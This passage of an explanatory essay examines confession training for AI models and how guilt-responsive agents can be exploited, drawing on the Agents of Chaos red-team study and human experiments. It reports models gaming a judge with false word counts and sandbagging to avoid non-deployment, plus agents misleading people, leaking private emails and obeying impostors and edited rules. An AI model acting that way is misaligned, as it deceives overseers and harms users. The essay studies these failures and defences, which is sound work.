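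Another experiment tested whether confessions stay honest when a model learns to cheat. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge scoring the answers was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. Its answers scored higher even as they became less accurate. The same judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly every failure.

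Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by comparing the effort involved. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a cheat, so cheating brings more reward. In the confession, the model could deny the cheat, again with a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But it could also point to the line of code that does the cheating, which the judge can easily verify. If that convinces the judge more than half the time, admitting the cheat earns more reward than denying it.

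### What confession leaves unchanged

OpenAI states that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. This follows from how the reward works. Suppose A earns 3 points for grabbing, 2 for sharing, and 1 more for honestly reporting which it did. Grabbing and admitting it earns 4 points, while sharing and saying so earns 3, so A still does better by grabbing. Because the bonus depends only on honesty, A also has no reason to grab just to have something to confess.

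Confession training therefore improves the second stage of correction and leaves the later stages to the developer or user. A developer can use the confessions to find which tasks encourage cheating, then change those tasks or penalise the cheating in other ways. If the developer used the confession itself to lower the answer's reward, the model would again have a reason to hide its faults. A user could give the model its confession about the letter and ask for a new version, but a model that cannot count words reliably might fail again.

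The method also depends on the model noticing what it did wrong. Almost all of the missed confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. Deliberate cheating was easier to expose because the model had the evidence. abhishuoza, a blogger who repeated the main experiments with a model of about 8 billion parameters, likewise found that honest confession relied heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. That model stayed honest despite instructions that discouraged honesty, except when given an explicit *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to override a model's training.

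Barak and colleagues also reported results from an improved version of the training. Before this training, the model often said only that it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. Afterwards, it was much more likely to name the instruction it had broken and say that it had failed. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it already reported this correctly most of the time before training.

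The exception was a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it appeared to confess less clearly than before. In most of the cases that the judge marked as failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit. A developer would need to know that reason to stop it happening again.

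A developer could instead read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Barak and colleagues compared confessions with the chain of thought using an automated monitor. The monitor did worse with confessions in many tests, although they helped in some. Many of these tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which is not what confessions are for. More generally, a confession follows a fixed form and may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. However, OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model had answered without any chain of thought.

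A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* accepts that the argument from effort probably holds today but doubts it will hold for much more capable systems. An admission points to the fault, so it is easy to check. But if a model says "this is fine", or admits to something trivial and calls it the worst thing it did, checking that statement is as hard as checking the original work. Current models confess partly because they are bad at predicting which lies would succeed. As they get better at this, the faults they leave out may increasingly be ones their developers could not have found without help.

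## How agents that respond to guilt can be exploited

If an agent reliably makes amends, anyone who can convince it that it has done wrong can influence what it does next. The wrong need not be real, since a message may be enough to trigger the agent's guilt. This makes false guilt easier to exploit than the other weaknesses described so far, in which defectors exploit agents with non-social guilt and patient opponents mislead no-regret learners.

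Suppose program A divides 10 units of storage between itself and B and follows the guilt-aversion rule. It gets 1 point for each unit it keeps and loses 2 points for each unit by which B's share falls short of what B expected. If B expects E units and A gives x, A's score is

(10 − x) − 2 × max(E − x, 0).

Each extra unit A gives takes 1 point off its score but avoids a 2-point guilt penalty, as long as B has received less than A thinks B expects. A therefore gives exactly what it thinks B expects. If B expects 3 units and says so, A gives 3 and keeps 7. If B falsely claims to expect 9, A gives 9 and keeps 1, so B gains 6 units by lying.

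A's guilt penalty is zero in both cases because A always gives enough to avoid it, so a designer who looked for exploitation in A's guilt records would find none. Changing the penalty's weight would not help either. Any weight above 1 leads to the same division, and with a weight below 1, A gives B nothing, even when B's expectation is genuine.

### How people use guilt on each other

People respond to this kind of pressure, but they apply it less than they could. *Exploiting the guilt aversion of others* (Cardella, 2015) studied a game in which the second player chose between two outcomes. The kind choice gave the first player $10 and the second $4. The selfish choice gave the first player either $0 or $6, depending on chance, and the second $6. The first player usually learned in advance which amount it would be, and could tell the second player or withhold the information, but could not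 lie.

Second players made the kind choice 40% of the time when they knew that the first player would otherwise get nothing, 11% when they received no message, and 6% when they knew that the first player would get $6 anyway. A first player who wanted to exploit guilt should therefore have disclosed the payoff when it was zero and hidden it when it was $6. But first players disclosed the zero 70% of the time and the $6 60% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.215). Cardella suggests that some did not foresee the effect of disclosure, some felt guilty about making others feel guilty, and some wanted to appear honest.

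Guilt is not the only possible explanation for the second players' behaviour, because someone who cares about the other player's earnings would also be kinder when kindness is worth $10 to that player than when it is worth $4. The first players' restraint would not protect an artificial agent, because a program trained only to maximise its payoff would have no incentive to show the same restraint. If nobody verified its messages, such a program could also learn to lie.

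### The *Agents of Chaos* study

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make six language-model agents fail. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory, access to a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Each had an owner, but other people could message it too, against the software's security advice. Four agents, including Ash and Jarvis, ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

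In the clearest case of guilt, Ash was at fault because it had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected this and later offers as inadequate, and Ash kept conceding more. It deleted details about all the researchers from its long-term memory, showed the complainant internal records and agreed to leave the server. It also began turning away users who had nothing to do with the dispute.

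Some of what Ash said was misleading. It said the record was gone, although the names were still in the text of its current session. It announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, then replied to the next person who addressed it. The researcher used such inconsistencies to demand more.

Ash refused to delete its entire memory file, even when the researcher offered forgiveness in return. It also dropped its promise to leave the server as soon as its owner said the server was Ash's.

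The table compares this case with others from the study.

| Agent | Did anyone blame it for a fault? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | Yes, for naming people without consent | Deleted records and agreed to leave, but kept its memory file |
| Ash | Yes, for a breach of privacy after a technical error | Disclosed a list of 124 emails and the text of nine |
| Jarvis | No | Disclosed private emails that contained bank details |
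| Doug and Mira | No | Carried out most file requests from someone who was not their owner |
| Ash | No | Refused to forge the sender of an email |
| Jarvis | No | Refused to alter stored emails |
| Doug and Mira | No | Rejected a message from someone posing as their owner |

### Guilt, compliance or poor judgement of authority

Shapira and colleagues suspect that Ash gave in because training had made the underlying model helpful and responsive to distress. Gabriele Sarti, one of the researchers, says in Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test* that these qualities "became mechanisms of exploitation". The researchers put "guilt" in quotation marks and did not examine the model's internal activity.

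If agents conceded because of a guilt-like mechanism, they would concede more when they had caused the harm themselves. A merely compliant agent would give way to anyone who insisted, and one with poor judgement of authority would follow instructions from people with no right to give them. Compliance and poor judgement can explain most of the cases in the table, since agents disclosed emails and carried out file requests when nobody had blamed them. Shapira and colleagues argue that the agents had no reliable way to tell whom they served, and tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or coercively.

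Deference to authority also explains Ash's response to its owner better than guilt does. After the owner's message, Ash stopped trying to leave as a way of making amends, even though the message had not reduced the harm done by the post.

Blame may still have made matters worse. Ash refused to forge an email but went to great lengths over its own post. But these were different requests, and the researchers did not make the same request with and without blame. The person who blamed Ash in the case of the 124 emails also said that time was running out, so urgency alone could explain the disclosure.

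An experiment could separate these causes by randomly assigning agents to one of three situations: the agent has harmed someone, someone falsely accuses it, or someone is equally upset about harm that another agent caused. All the agents then receive the same request. If they concede equally in all three situations, they are responding to distress rather than to their own fault. Varying whether the owner makes the request would measure the effect of authority.

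The refusals do not show that Doug, Mira or Jarvis would resist guilt, because no refusal came after the agent itself had done something wrong. Doug and Mira's rejection of the impostor was also weaker than it looked. The impostor had told them that someone had stolen their owner's chat account, and they checked this by asking that same account. In another case, Doug refused a file request and warned Mira, which had already complied with the same request. Mira promised to refuse in future, but the researchers found no record of this promise in its memory files.

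Shapira and colleagues show that an agent can respond to a real fault with repairs that go far beyond the damage. Removing the name would have been a proportionate repair, but Ash treated the complainant's dissatisfaction as a sign that it had to do more. A guilt penalty that ends only when the victim is satisfied lets the victim control how much the agent gives up. The study looked for failures without measuring their frequency, so it does not show how often agents give in.

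### Repair at someone else's expense

Ash's concessions also affected its owner and the users it turned away, who had no part in the dispute. Guilty people can likewise make amends by giving less to someone uninvolved. In the experiments in *What Is Moral About Guilt?* (de Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues, 2011), participants divided resources between themselves, someone they had harmed and an uninvolved person. Guilty participants gave the victim more than participants in a neutral state did, and took the difference from the uninvolved person's share rather than their own.

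Scaffidi Abbate, Misuraca and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Guilt and Empathy on Prosocial Behavior*, repeated one of these experiments with 30 students in Palermo. Each student played a fast letter-recognition game, first to win three lottery tickets for themselves and then to win three for a partner. The experimenters told all the students that they had won their own tickets but that their partner would get none. They told half the students that this was because of their own poor performance, and the other half that the partner was responsible. Students who were told it was because of their own performance reported more guilt, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.7 for the others.

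Each student then divided six more tickets among themselves, the partner and a third person. Guilty students gave the partner significantly more than the others did (p = 0.002) and the third person significantly less (p = 0.013). The number they kept did not differ significantly (p = 0.24). With only 15 students in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect whether guilty students kept slightly fewer tickets, but its results match those of de Hooge and colleagues.

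A similar preference appears when people make amends for their country. In *Members of Transgressor Groups Prefer Reparations to Come from Third Parties* (Sekerdej and Giner-Sorolla, 2022), 140 Polish participants read about the mistreatment of refugees in Poland, then divided €1 million between those refugees, a Polish fund and global institutions that help refugees. On average, they gave the refugees 36% if the money came from the European Union and 24% if it came from Poland. They reported more shame than guilt, so this result may be due more to shame.

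Program A would behave the same way if it could take storage from a third program, C. A gives up its own units only if its guilt weight is above 1. Taking units from C doesn't reduce A's share, so if the penalty ignores C, any weight above zero is enough to make A take them.

When an assistant serves several people, compensating one can harm another. Suppose it gives three colleagues, A, B and C, four hours of computing time each per day, and one day it ruins two hours of B's work. It can make up for this the next day by giving B six hours and C two. B has then recovered the loss and the assistant's guilt falls to zero, but C has lost two hours through no fault of their own. If B's complaint was false, nobody had lost anything until the assistant took time from C. Because only complaints trigger the assistant's guilt, people who complain least will tend to lose time to those who complain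 most.

### Defences and their costs

The evidence for possible defences comes mainly from people and simple simulations, and not from AI agents under this kind of pressure.

An agent can check whether the harm occurred and whether it still needs repair. Suppose A repays losses in full, and B has lost 3 units but claims 9. Suppose also that B has left a deposit of 12 units, which it forfeits if a check exposes the lie. If A checks a share p of all claims, lying gains B an average of

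6(1 − p) − 12p

units, which is negative once p is above 1/3. Without a deposit, B would lose nothing by trying, so A would have to check every claim. Checks take time, and people who have suffered a real loss but cannot prove it may get nothing.

People seem to consider whether harm remains. *The exemplary social emotion guilt* (de Hooge, 2012) found across five experiments that people felt less guilty and did less to make amends once someone else had repaired the damage. An agent with a similar rule would stop compensating a user whose lost files had been restored from a backup. But checking would not have protected Ash, whose fault was real.

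A also cannot check what B privately expected. A can avoid this problem by relying on an agreement instead. If they agree in advance that B will get 3 units, B's later claim to have expected 9 has no effect. Agreements helped apologising agents in the simulations by Han and colleagues described earlier, but those agents could not lie about what they expected. Agreements also take effort to arrange, cannot cover every kind of harm in advance and do not protect people outside them.

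The agreement also has to be secure. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, Ash adopted written rules that an outsider could still edit. At first, Ash refused the outsider's added instructions about half the time, but after the outsider reworded them it eventually followed them all, removing people from the server among other things.

A cap on repair limits the damage when a false claim succeeds. Some people seem to apply such a cap. *The limits of guilt* reports experiments in which one person decided how to split a sum with another. Deciders gave more as the recipient expected more, until the expectation passed about half the sum. They then gave less, apparently to punish recipients for asking too much.

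If A never gave more than half, B would get 5 units by claiming 9, which is still 2 more than it honestly expected. If A also gave less as claims rose above half, B would do best to claim exactly 5. A cap therefore reduces the gain from lying but does not remove it. B could also get around the cap by making several smaller claims, unless A added them together. A cap would also hurt people with large, genuine losses, who would not recover the part above it.

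It would be better to limit an agent like Ash to repairing the damage. Ash could remove the name and correct the post, but would need its owner's approval to do more. The owner's message ended the dispute at once, which suggests that this could work. But the owner has to be available, and the agent has to recognise them. In a separate test, Ash obeyed an impostor using its owner's name.

Finally, the penalty can count losses to third parties. If the assistant's guilt covers C's lost hours as well as B's, moving two hours from C to B no longer reduces that guilt. The assistant would have to use spare capacity or leave B's loss uncompensated. Keeping spare capacity for repairs gives everyone less time on ordinary days.

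Scaffidi Abbate and colleagues tested a human version of this defence with 60 students. Half of them read a note from the third person describing a recent break-up, and imagined how she felt. The guilty students in this half still gave more to the victim, but they took the tickets mainly from their own share rather than the third person's. The evidence is weak, because each group had only 15 students and the result for the change in what they kept was borderline (p = 0.05). The defence also has a drawback, since the experimenters had made up the note, and anyone whose losses an agent counts could influence it with a false story in the same way.
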